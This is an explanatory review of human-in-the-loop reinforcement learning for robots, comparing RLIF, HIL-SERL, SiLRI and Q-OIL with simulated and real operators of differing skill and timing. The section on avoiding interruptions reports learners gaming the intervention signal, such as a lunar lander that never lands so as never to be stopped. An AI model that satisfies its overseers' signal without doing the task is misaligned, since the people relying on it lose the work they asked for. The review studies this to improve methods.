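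The late-braking safety driver shows how this differs from copying. Suppose a car approaches a queue of traffic and can hold its speed or ease off. If it holds its speed, the driver brakes hard 20 steps later. The RLIF learner lowers its estimate for the step before the braking, then for the step before that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, holding speed ends up with a value of about −0.82. Easing off leads to no intervention and has a value of 0, so the learner eases off, although the driver never demonstrated it.

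The penalty also spreads to earlier steps unrelated to the danger, such as a harmless lane change. This need not mislead the learner if it has tried both lanes and the driver braked in each, because neither lane will then look better.

The learner still trains on the steps the teacher controls, but it treats them as more experience of what actions lead to. Bad corrections therefore do less damage than they would to a learner that imitated the teacher. This is useful with real people, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 30.1% of human takeovers moved the robot away from its goal. The position of the penalty can matter, however. In a comparison in *ROVE*, moving it from after the operator's hesitant first movements to the start of the takeover lowered a humanoid's success at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%.

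Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a six-by-six grid, small enough for the learner to compute its values exactly. The learner found the right route within 20 rounds of interventions without receiving the task reward.

### A teacher with separate skills for acting and noticing

For larger tasks, Luo and colleagues built a simulated teacher with a policy for choosing actions and a value function, Q_ref, for noticing trouble. Q_ref comes from a reference policy that may be much better than the teacher's own. Similarly, a bad driver may still see that someone else is following the car ahead too closely.

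In state s, let a_T be the action the teacher would take and a_L the learner's. The probability that the teacher intervenes is

- β, if Q_ref(s, a_T) > Q_ref(s, a_L) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

The threshold δ is the loss the teacher tolerates. β is typically 0.95, so the teacher misses 5% of the errors it should catch and interrupts 5% of acceptable actions.

In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold. The teacher objects if the learner's action is worth less than 97% of the value of the teacher's own action. If the teacher's action is worth 50, it objects to anything worth less than 48.5. Few people could reliably spot such a small difference in a single step.

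For comparison, they also tested a teacher who intervened at random moments, so that the timing carried no information about mistakes.

### Results for good and bad teachers

The three main simulated tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs, and hopping. The table shows success rates for the pen task and scores for the other two, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. The last column gives the best result in each row from four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger, a choice that favours these imitation methods.

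| Task | Teacher's skill at acting | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Best imitation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | about 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110% | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | about 70% | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | about 20% | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109 | 94 | 87 |
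| Hopper | about 40% | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The weakest walking teacher trained a learner that scored 103, about five times the teacher's own score. When the same teacher intervened at random, the learner scored only 19, and the best imitator scored 20. With well-timed interventions, the teacher's skill at acting made almost no difference on the walker and the hopper. It mattered more on the pen task, where success fell from 88% to 64% with a less skilled teacher.

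The timing of interventions mattered less when the teacher was very good. On the walker, random interventions by the strongest teacher gave a score of 107, probably because the teacher's good walking became part of the training data. One version of HG-DAgger did slightly better than RLIF there. Timing also mattered less on the hopper, where random interventions by the middle teacher gave a score of 104.

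Every learner started with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations, so the weak teachers were not its only source of help. RLIF gave every step in these demonstrations a reward of 0, the highest it offers, which in effect marked the expert's behaviour as faultless. A learner that only copied the demonstrations, with no interventions, scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper.

Compared with those scores, well-timed interventions by the weakest teachers added 59 points on the walker and 43 on the hopper, but only 10 on the pen, which is less than the variation in the results. When the learner instead imitated the same teachers' corrections, even the best version scored at least 24 points below plain copying on every task. Adding a bad teacher's actions to an imitator's examples makes it lose some of what it learned from the expert.

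Well-timed interventions also require a learning algorithm that can use them. Luo and colleagues tried them with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, IQL, which stays closer to the actions in its data. With the weakest teachers, IQL scored 41 on the pen task, 47 on the walker and 25 on the hopper.

### When the teacher's judgement gets worse

Luo and colleagues then varied the quality of the value function on the walker by training it on data from walkers at about 10%, 60% or 110% of the expert's level. They paired each version with each teacher.

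| Teacher's skill at acting | Judgement from a 10% walker | Judgement from a 60% walker | Judgement from a 110% walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (about 110%) | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Middle | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| Weakest (about 20%) | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The paper gives the middle teacher's skill as 70% in the main results and 40% here, but the scores match, so it is probably the same teacher.

With the weakest teacher, better judgement about when to intervene raised the learner's score from 34 to 103. The 34 was below the 44 the learner could have reached by copying the starting demonstrations. Once the judgement was excellent, replacing the weakest teacher with the strongest added only 6 points. The strongest teacher with the worst judgement averaged 79, but its results varied by about 50 points either way.

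The last column repeats the walker scores from the main results, so the weak walking teachers in those results judged the learner using the values of a better-than-expert walker. RLIF is good evidence that someone who performs a task badly can train a good learner, provided they are very good at noticing its mistakes.

The two skills are probably harder to separate in people. A researcher can pair any policy with any value function, but a person learns much of what a mistake looks like by attempting the task. Some separation is still plausible, because a robot operator may know exactly where the gripper should go but struggle to steer it there.

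### What the bound guarantees

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy:

V* − V_learner ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_teacher) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is a total task reward, though the learner never receives that reward in training. V* is the reward for the best possible policy, V_ref for the reference policy on which the teacher's judgement is based, and V_teacher for the teacher's own actions. ε is the share of states in which the learner's actions differ from the teacher's or the share in which they differ from the reference policy's, whichever is larger.

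The minimum means the better of the teacher's two skills sets the bound. Suppose the best policy would earn 100, the reference policy 90 and the teacher 20. The minimum is then 10, because the teacher's judgement is only 10 points short of ideal. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall in the teacher's own actions, which is 80. RLIF's smaller bound is consistent with the experiments, but it doesn't prove that RLIF loses less on a particular task.

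The last term makes the bound much weaker when the teacher acts badly but judges well. The proof assumes that the teacher's own actions would not trigger an intervention when compared with what the reference policy would have done. Such a teacher can lose at most δ per step relative to the reference policy, or δ/(1 − γ) in total. If the teacher earns 20 and the reference policy earns 90, the assumption holds only if δ/(1 − γ) is at least 70, which makes the last term at least 70ε. If ε is one half, that term is at least 35, and the bound allows a loss of at least 45 points instead of 10.

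### Avoiding interruptions without doing the task

The simulated teacher in the experiments uses a more lenient test, which compares the learner's action with the teacher's. A learner that copied a bad teacher exactly would always pass, so the teacher would intervene only in random false alarms. That learner would earn the same intervention reward as one that performed the task perfectly.

Many policies may avoid interventions, and the reward doesn't favour the useful ones. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that RLIF in effect chooses among the uninterrupted policies as if the task had no reward, favouring those that vary their actions most. This doesn't matter if the teacher objects to every departure from the best action, because only the best policy remains. But if the teacher objects only to one dangerous action, almost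 any policy that avoids it will go uninterrupted.

They demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor, also a program, stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The supervisor applied its rule without error, but the rule covered only dangerous descents, not failure to land.

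Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT, a method that also penalises the learner for departing from a starting policy. They trained the starting policy on demonstrations, which supplied the information about the goal that the interventions lacked, and the learner landed successfully. A starting policy trained only to avoid interventions landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it. The expert demonstrations in the RLIF experiments may have helped in a similar way, by steering the learner towards policies that did the task.

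A learner penalised only for interventions can get worse late in training. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. For the first 3,000 steps, RLIF with only the intervention penalty did about as well as a version that also had rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. The penalty-only version then deteriorated rapidly, which they attribute to the learner mainly avoiding interventions.

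### Missed, mistaken and late interventions

A teacher who notices the right things may still be unreliable, but random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. Pronovost and colleagues made their lunar lander supervisor miss 60% of the steps where it should have intervened. RLIF's success rate was 56%, compared with 66% when the supervisor missed none, a difference well within the uncertainty of the results. If the supervisor misses a random share p of these steps, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to 1 − p but still applies to the same actions.

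Each false alarm ended the episode, so the learner saw less of what came later. Even so, RLIF's results showed no clear downward trend as false alarms became more common.

A fixed delay in intervening moves the penalty to the wrong step every time. RLIF succeeded in 62% of landings with no delay, 46% with a delay of four steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps (about three seconds at ten steps a second). RIFT succeeded about 99% of the time at every delay, because the starting policy still guided it.

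The late-braking driver is an easier case than a fixed delay because the danger is still present when the driver brakes, so the car can connect the penalty with being too close and too fast. With a fixed delay, the penalty may arrive after the learner has corrected its mistake and so punish the correction. The lander tests were also harsher than those of Luo and colleagues, because the supervisor stopped the craft and never showed how to recover.

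Late interventions also hurt imitation learning. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on either early or late corrections, in equal amounts. The humanoid scored 4,165 with early corrections and 3,343 with late ones. On real robots, Zhao and colleagues observed that the timing of human interventions significantly affected learning.

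A teacher who knows they were late can supply some of the missing information. Zhu and colleagues asked people supervising a simulated car to grade each intervention from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash they could no longer prevent. The learner copied the person's corrections and used the grades to compare stretches of driving and estimate which actions had caused the trouble. On a simulated motorway, 34% of its drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. With rougher grades, 58% of its drives ended this way. The method tolerates slow reactions, but it relies on the person to recognise afterwards how serious the situation had become.

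### Real robots and the missing task reward

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm while a person watched and intervened using a 3D mouse. The learner started from five imperfect demonstrations and worked from camera images. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials.

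These results show that a real person's timing can be good enough, at least on short tasks where failure is easy to see. Luo and colleagues describe the operator in the peg task as an expert user, so it is unclear whether a novice's timing would be good enough too. Zhang and colleagues had less success using RLIF to train a robot to insert a USB plug. They suggest that the operators intervened late or wrongly because the task required precision and part of the view was blocked.

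RLIF has no task reward to correct the error when a teacher keeps interrupting a correct movement. Suppose a nervous operator always interrupts once as the gripper approaches the socket. Under RLIF's original reward, inserting the plug earns −1 and staying away earns 0, so the learner should stay away. Zhang and colleagues add 10 points for success. Ignoring discounting and small time penalties, inserting the plug then earns 9, so the learner should insert it despite the interruption.

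RLIF had this extra reward in the USB test and still did poorly, so a task reward does not make badly timed interventions easy to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, estimates the range of possible outcomes for each action instead of only the average, and favours actions whose bad outcomes are mildest. After 35 to 60 minutes of training with the same kinds of reward, it exceeded 90% success on the USB task and on picking up a spoon.

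## Skilled and unskilled operators correcting a real robot

A reward for success also lets a learner use an operator's corrections as experience without having to copy them. HIL-SERL works this way but can be slow to learn. A later method, SiLRI, is designed to learn faster by copying operators where their actions are consistent.

### Corrections as extra experience

Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An operator first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes control with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to fail. A separate program, the success detector, examines the camera images and gives a reward when the task is complete.

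The learner keeps two stores of experience. One holds the demonstrations and corrections, and the other holds everything that happens during practice, including a second copy of the corrections. The learner trains on equal numbers of examples from each store, so if the operator controls 10% of the practice steps, about 55% of the training examples come from a person.

These examples influence the robot only through the value estimates. A correction that leads quickly to success raises the values of its actions more than a slow, clumsy one does, because γ discounts later rewards. The robot can therefore find better actions than the operator's.

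HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning averaged 49.7%, although in most tasks it had as many episodes and a similar amount of correction. Robots trained with HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for those trained by imitation.

In tests on three tasks, the robot never succeeded when it had neither demonstrations nor corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always succeeded at flipping an object in a pan, but it inserted a memory card in only 48% of trials and never managed to fit a car dashboard panel. Luo, Xu and colleagues expect HIL-SERL's advantage over imitation to grow as corrections get worse, but they did not vary the operator's skill in their experiments.

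Even good corrections can mislead the learner. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long interventions that finish the task, because the learner then overestimates values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, explain that the learner can credit the robot's mistakes with a success that depended on the operator. For example, if the robot drifts off course, the operator takes over, and a success worth 10 points comes 20 steps after the drift, a learner with γ = 0.97 may credit the drift with about 5.4 points. That would be correct if the robot could have recovered by itself, but it needed the operator's help.

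PACT finds stretches before an intervention where the robot lost progress and lowers the values of its actions there. Its average success rate across five tasks was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. However, PACT assumes that the operator's action is better than the one it replaces and trains the robot to move towards it, which makes PACT less tolerant of bad corrections than HIL-SERL.

### How SiLRI decides when to copy

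HIL-SERL distinguishes good corrections from bad ones only through its value estimates, which are unreliable early in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that copying people is the faster way to learn in states where they know what to do. SiLRI uses the consistency of people's actions as a proxy for quality. In the Chinese knot task, people acted consistently in some parts but not in others.

A neural network first learns from the demonstrations and corrections to estimate the average human action in each state, h(s), and how much human actions vary around it, σ(s). The robot's policy π then has to collect as much task reward as possible while obeying the constraint

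‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s), for every state s

The left side is the distance between the robot's action and the average human action, and κ is a constant that sets how strict the limit is. The more human actions vary in a state, the further the robot's action may be from the average.

A second network enforces the limit by choosing a multiplier, λ(s), for each state. The policy trains by minimising

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

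The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the average human action. The policy is trained only to maximise reward when λ = 0, and almost only to imitate when λ is very large.

In the working version, the multiplier rises while the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1, where the 0.1 is a small extra allowance, and otherwise falls towards zero. It changes slowly because training would become unstable if it grew too fast.

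This example uses invented numbers for two states in the knot task. Each of the robot's six movement controls ranges from −1 to 1. In both states, the robot's action differs from the average human action by about 0.32 on every control, which gives a squared distance of 0.6.

| | Picking up the knot | Hanging it on the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in human actions, σ | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Allowed squared distance, 6σ + 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
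| Current squared distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effect on the multiplier | Rises, for example to 3 | Falls, for example to 0.25 |
| Weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ) | 25% | 80% |
| Weight on imitation, λ/(1 + λ) | 75% | 20% |

The robot stays closer to the human action when picking up the knot and mostly follows its own value estimates when hanging it. If those estimates favour a different action, the limit lets the robot's action differ from the human average by up to 0.47 units (√0.22) in the first state and 1.38 (√1.9) in the second.

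Operators may vary for harmless reasons. Someone who grasps an object sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right is using two good methods, although their average may be useless. SiLRI handles this because the large variation loosens the limit. It works less well when the operator always grasps from the left but the robot would do better from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections often follow a different strategy from the robot's final one.

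The estimate of σ also depends on factors other than the operator. Zhao and colleagues found that it could shrink to almost zero during training, so they update the network that estimates it only after collecting 50 new human steps. The network also has to extrapolate in states that only the robot has visited.

### Results on eight tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on two types of robot arm. The eight tasks were moving bread, picking up a spoon, folding a rag, opening a cabinet, closing a bin, pushing a T-shaped block into position, hanging a knot and inserting a USB plug. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task after 20 demonstrations, and the same person operated the robot for every method within a task. An episode counted as a success only if the robot finished without help.

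SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. Zhao and colleagues report the same advantage in a 2026 version of the paper that covers nine tasks. SiLRI also completed the USB and bin tasks in fewer steps than the human operators.

HG-DAgger, which learns only by imitation, did better than all the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their robots could move objects up to 30 centimetres in each direction, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and could rotate freely. A larger space takes longer to explore, which slows reinforcement learning more than imitation.

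HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections, did not keep its lead. On the knot task, it fell to 40%, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour. Operators often fumbled for a long time trying to get the soft knot over the small hook, and Zhao and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's decline to the growing number of these poor corrections among the examples it copied.

After training, they tested each method 15 times on four tasks, then another 15 times while someone moved the object. The table gives success rates in percent, without and with this disturbance. ConRFT is a reinforcement learning method that starts from a large pretrained robot model and gives imitation a small fixed weight.

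| Method | Close bin | Push T-shaped block | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93 / 7 | 53 / 27 | 53 / 27 | 87 / 27 |
| HIL-SERL | 93 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 47 / 27 |
| ConRFT | 100 / 47 | 47 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 87 / 60 |
| SiLRI | 100 / 93 | 67 / 47 | 100 / 53 | 87 / 80 |

SiLRI did best or tied for best in every column, although 15 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. It beat HG-DAgger at pushing the block by only ten successes to eight, but the difference on the knot is much clearer.

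SiLRI's success rate fell from 100% to 53% when someone moved the knot. The robot usually failed because it reached the knot but did not close its gripper. Zhao and colleagues had trained the gripper by simple imitation, so the failure came from the part of the robot's behaviour that the reward could not improve.

Another laboratory got a different ranking. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the published code for the same methods on their own robot, also with 20 demonstrations per task. At pushing a T-shaped block, HG-DAgger succeeded in 86.7% of trials, SiLRI in 55% and HIL-SERL in 16.7%. SiLRI never did worse than HIL-SERL on their five tasks, but HG-DAgger beat SiLRI on all of them. Their operators may have given better corrections, which would favour imitation methods such as HG-DAgger, or SiLRI may have needed more adjustment to the new robot. The evidence that SiLRI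 outperforms imitation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it outperforms HIL-SERL.

### What reward and imitation each contribute

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of SiLRI one at a time on the bin task. Without the reward term, the robot had some success after about ten minutes but ended up much worse. Without the imitation term, it did about as well as the full method but took 13 minutes longer to reach that level.

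They also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed value of 0.5. The robot again learned quickly and could close the bin by itself after ten minutes, but its performance dropped later as more poor corrections came in. In the full method, the average multiplier typically started above 1 and then fell. In the cabinet task, it settled at about 0.3, so imitation still had nearly a quarter of the weight at the end.

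On this task, imitation made learning faster and reward determined how good the robot eventually became. This is encouraging because it suggests that weak operators' clumsiness slows learning without lowering final performance. But closing the bin was one of the easier tasks, and HIL-SERL succeeded at it 93% of the time without an imitation term. HIL-SERL never succeeded on the knot task, so imitation may determine whether the robot can learn that task within an hour.

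Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that any lasting penalty for departing from human actions can hold a robot back. Their method, ReF-HIL, lets the robot choose freely among actions close enough to ones that people have used. When they added an imitation penalty within that range, success at routing two cables after 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%. They trained each version only once. The penalty also had a fixed weight, so the result supports Zhao and colleagues' case against fixed weights as much as it challenges SiLRI.

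### One skilled operator and one unskilled

Zhao and colleagues also compared two operators on the task of pushing the T-shaped block. The skilled operator was familiar with the controls and with when to intervene, while the unskilled operator tended to make mistakes when intervening. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete the task, and the unskilled one needed 125, about 26% more. Each operator trained one robot with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger.

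| Method | Average success rate | Variation between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | About 74% between 50 and 60 minutes | Small |
| HG-DAgger | 63% at 60 minutes | Large, with a lower confidence bound that fell to about 40% |

SiLRI's results depended less on who operated the robot, as expected if the reward can correct for clumsy actions. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether a real robot needs a skilled human teacher, but it is limited.

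Each operator did only one run with each method, so the effect of skill can't be separated from chance variation in training. The paper gives averages and a confidence interval but no separate scores for the two operators. The 40% is therefore a rough indication of spread, not the score of the robot the unskilled operator trained, though that robot presumably did worse.

The skill gap was also modest, since the unskilled operator could do the task, only more slowly. Zhao and colleagues list a limit of 120 steps for the robot's own attempts at this task, so the unskilled operator's average attempt would have been slightly too slow to count. The operator was therefore mediocre, but much better than the simulated teacher whose typical suggestion was worse than a random one. The number of steps measures speed, so it is little help in determining whether the operator's mistakes were random or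 systematic.

The two operators did not train robots with HIL-SERL, so the comparison cannot show whether SiLRI's stability came from its adjustable imitation or from having a task reward.

### Operators who are consistently wrong

SiLRI's stand-in for quality fails when an operator makes the same mistake every time. Suppose an operator always steers about 0.8 units too far to the left on one control, with a variation of 0.02. SiLRI allows the robot to move 0.47 units away from the operator's average action, so the robot would still steer 0.33 units too far to the left, even if its value estimates were clearly higher for actions further right. An operator with the same average error but a variation of 0.3 would do less damage, because the limit would be 1.38 units, which is enough to correct the error completely.

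SiLRI therefore handles noisy teachers better than teachers with systematic errors. The fixed allowance of 0.1 still helps with small systematic errors, because even if the operator never varied, the robot could correct an error of up to about 0.32 units on one control.

In practice, an operator can be consistent without giving good help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to redirect it once per run. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, and their timing varied less. But the robot explored more after help from experienced operators than it did alone, and not significantly more after help from novices. However, the experienced operators, of whom there were only five, were consistent about where they sent the robot, which is closer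 to what SiLRI measures.

SiLRI also does not account for variation in when people intervene. Zhang and colleagues, who include some of the SiLRI researchers, later had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

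*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes an alternative: a learner that compares the operator's recorded action with the one its own policy would take, then imitates whichever has the higher Q-value. This learner could stop copying the operator's habitual swerve to the left once it had good evidence that another action was better. But it needs accurate value estimates to recognise a bad action, and Zhao and colleagues added imitation because early estimates were unreliable.

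### The judgement SiLRI still needs

SiLRI's task reward depends partly on people. Zhao and colleagues note that a success detector with 95% precision before the robot starts practising can still make many mistakes during practice. An episode ends as soon as the detector reports success, so even rare false positives add up. If the detector had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting success at each step, 63% of 100-step attempts would end with a false reward.

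Operators therefore used a foot pedal to correct the detector during training, and the detector was retrained on the corrected labels. An operator who steers badly can still correct the detector accurately, much as weak teachers with sound judgement could train good learners with RLIF in the work of Luo and colleagues. But an operator who mistook a half-inserted plug for a fully inserted one would teach the robot to stop there, and SiLRI has no other measure of success to reveal the error.

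Zhao and colleagues also gave operators written rules on when to intervene, because they had found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning and made the robot too reliant on help:

- Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
- When the robot first goes badly off course, do nothing until the episode runs out of time.
- If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the problem begins.
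- After five failed episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The researchers admit that operators could not follow the rules strictly. Still, the rules replaced some of the judgement about timing that an unskilled operator might lack, and they may have narrowed the difference between the two operators in the block-pushing test. Following the rules also takes some skill, because an operator who could not do the task at all could not provide the 20 starting demonstrations or the new one that the last rule requires.

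## How people in fact correct robots

Most of the evidence that weak teachers can train good learners comes from experiments with simulated teachers. Researchers can set a simulated teacher's skill exactly and run it thousands of times. But the results carry over to real people only if they intervene at similar moments and correct the robot in similar ways.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that "simulated oracles do not behave like humans" and that results with simulated and human teachers can differ. In a Pac-Man experiment in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, learners did better with real people than with a simulated teacher that followed the same early-advice strategy. The simulated teacher gave clearly bad feedback in some states, while a person might approve of several good strategies.

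Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how people correct a robot. They used the results to build a more realistic simulated teacher and a learning method called Q-OIL.

### Eight people and a simulated arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants each supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The arm was training with HIL-SERL, which treats corrections as extra experience. Participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse that moved the gripper in three directions and opened or closed it. The researchers left out rotation to make correcting easier. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

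A reference learner trained on each task provided the value estimates, Q* and V*, used to grade the corrections. The only reward was 1 for success, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state d steps from success has a value of about 0.99ᵈ, or 0.61 at 50 steps. Values can therefore be converted into steps. Any errors in the reference learner's estimates carry over into the grades.

### Waiting for a stall

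RLIF's simulated teacher objects when the robot's current action is worth much less than its own. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a similar rule, except that the person has to guess what the robot will do next. The probability of an intervention is

Φ( Q(s, a_T) − E[Q(s, a_L)] − c )

Here a_T is the teacher's action, E averages over the actions the teacher expects from the learner, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ turns the result into a probability. In a study with ten people, this rule predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But the rule uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see what happens before they step in.

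People don't seem to take over in response to single bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the Q* of each robot action by the Q* of the best action in that state, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. If single bad actions had prompted the takeovers, the robot's actions at those moments should have been worse than its others.

Progress over the preceding steps, measured as the change in value over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), was a better guide to when people took over. They tended to do so after the value had plateaued or fallen. This makes sense because one bad movement is hard to see. An action that wastes two steps still has 98% of the best action's value, but a gripper that has hovered beside a can for 20 steps is obviously stuck.

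The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. They may have been instructed to do this, which would make the result less surprising. The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues provides some independent support, because novices in that study also mentioned stalling and visible obstacles as reasons to step in.

People who wait for a robot to stall before correcting it can miss other failures. In one of the tunnel scenarios, the robot kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better alone than with human help.

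*When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), a study of parents, suggests why people wait. It models a parent who is unsure how skilled a child is and becomes less optimistic after each failed attempt. Suppose the child's success is worth 10 to the parent, taking over is worth 6, and each further attempt subtracts 1. Waiting is worthwhile while the chance of success on the next attempt is at least 1/4, because success is worth 4 more than taking over. A parent whose estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 with successive failures takes over after the third.

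Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of 60 parents helping children put on unfamiliar hockey clothes. Parents took over more on harder steps and when they thought the child was less skilled, as the model predicted. The same reasoning could explain why experienced operators in the tunnel study, who knew that the robot sometimes freed itself, waited longer than novices.

### How good the corrections were

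Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish after it by the number needed after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Corrections averaged 3.16, while demonstrations of the same kinds of task averaged 1.91, so people chose worse actions when they took over from a robot than when they controlled it from the start.

Mistakes near the goal have a large effect on the average. If success is one step away, an action that leaves three steps to go scores 3, but if success is 40 steps away, wasting two steps scores only 1.05. The average therefore does not mean that corrections made the whole task three times as long.

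A second measure scores each whole takeover by dividing the reduction in the distance to success by the number of steps the person took. Someone who takes 20 steps to bring the robot from 60 steps away to 50 scores 0.5. Of all takeovers, 83.0% scored below 1, the reference learner's pace. That includes the 30.1% that moved the robot further from success, so more than half of all takeovers helped, but more slowly than the reference learner would have.

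The human's action had a higher Q* than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. A method that copies every correction would often replace a better action with a worse one.

Some of these apparent mistakes may have been good actions from a different strategy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the fully trained robot's actions had higher values than human actions, even though people and the robot both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. They attribute this gap mainly to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A reference learner that always grasps from the right may also give too low a value to a good grasp from the left, so different strategies could explain part of the poor scores above. They explain less well why corrections scored worse than demonstrations, because people's own strategies affect both.

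*BEE* (2026) finds that human corrections are reliable along some dimensions of movement and variable along others. For example, an operator inserting a plug might be precise about its height but careless about its angle, and a single score for the whole action would not show this difference.

The assumption that corrections are good is still in use. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a large robot model that learns from actions labelled as good or bad. A value estimate determines the label for the robot's own actions, but every human correction is labelled good. The paper calls this "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but acknowledges that even experts can't guarantee consistent interventions.

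### A simulated teacher based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their findings into a progress-aware model of intervention. The simulated teacher takes over with

- probability α, if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- probability β, otherwise

They searched for the k and δ that best predicted real interventions, and used the same values for all participants and tasks. The fitted model looks back nine steps and has a threshold of −0.158, with α about 0.60 and β about 0.38. Because the threshold is negative, the higher probability applies only after a substantial loss of value. A robot 35 steps from success would lose about that much by falling back to about 60 steps away, perhaps by dropping the can. The model therefore responds more to setbacks than to standstills.

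After taking over, the simulated teacher acts like a partly trained robot that succeeds 50–70% of the time. It keeps control for a period drawn from the lengths of real takeovers, excluding the longest quarter of them.

The model predicted human interventions better than the alternatives, but not well:

| Simulated teacher | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
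|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

More than four in five of the simulated teacher's predicted interventions were false alarms. But it may not need to predict the exact moment someone steps in if researchers who use it reach the same conclusions about learning methods as they would with human teachers.

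To test this, four people supervised six methods on the cube and can tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, BC+RL (a standard mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning), HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the ranking with each simulated teacher.

The progress-based teacher ranked all six methods in the same order as the real people did, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two teachers' rankings matched less closely. The teacher that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, while random interventions improved HIL-SERL's results. A researcher who relied on either of these two teachers could have picked the wrong method for real users.

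Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But this is a single comparison, and swapping two neighbouring methods would have lowered the correlation to 0.94. The model's settings also came from people doing the same kinds of task, and two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL. Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule was not among the alternatives. It is not yet known whether the model would rank methods correctly for other robots or less experienced people.

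### A bonus for the person's actions

Q-OIL adds a small bonus, b, to the task reward for each step under human control, so the robot becomes more likely to try what the person did. If the action turns out badly, the task reward still counts against it.

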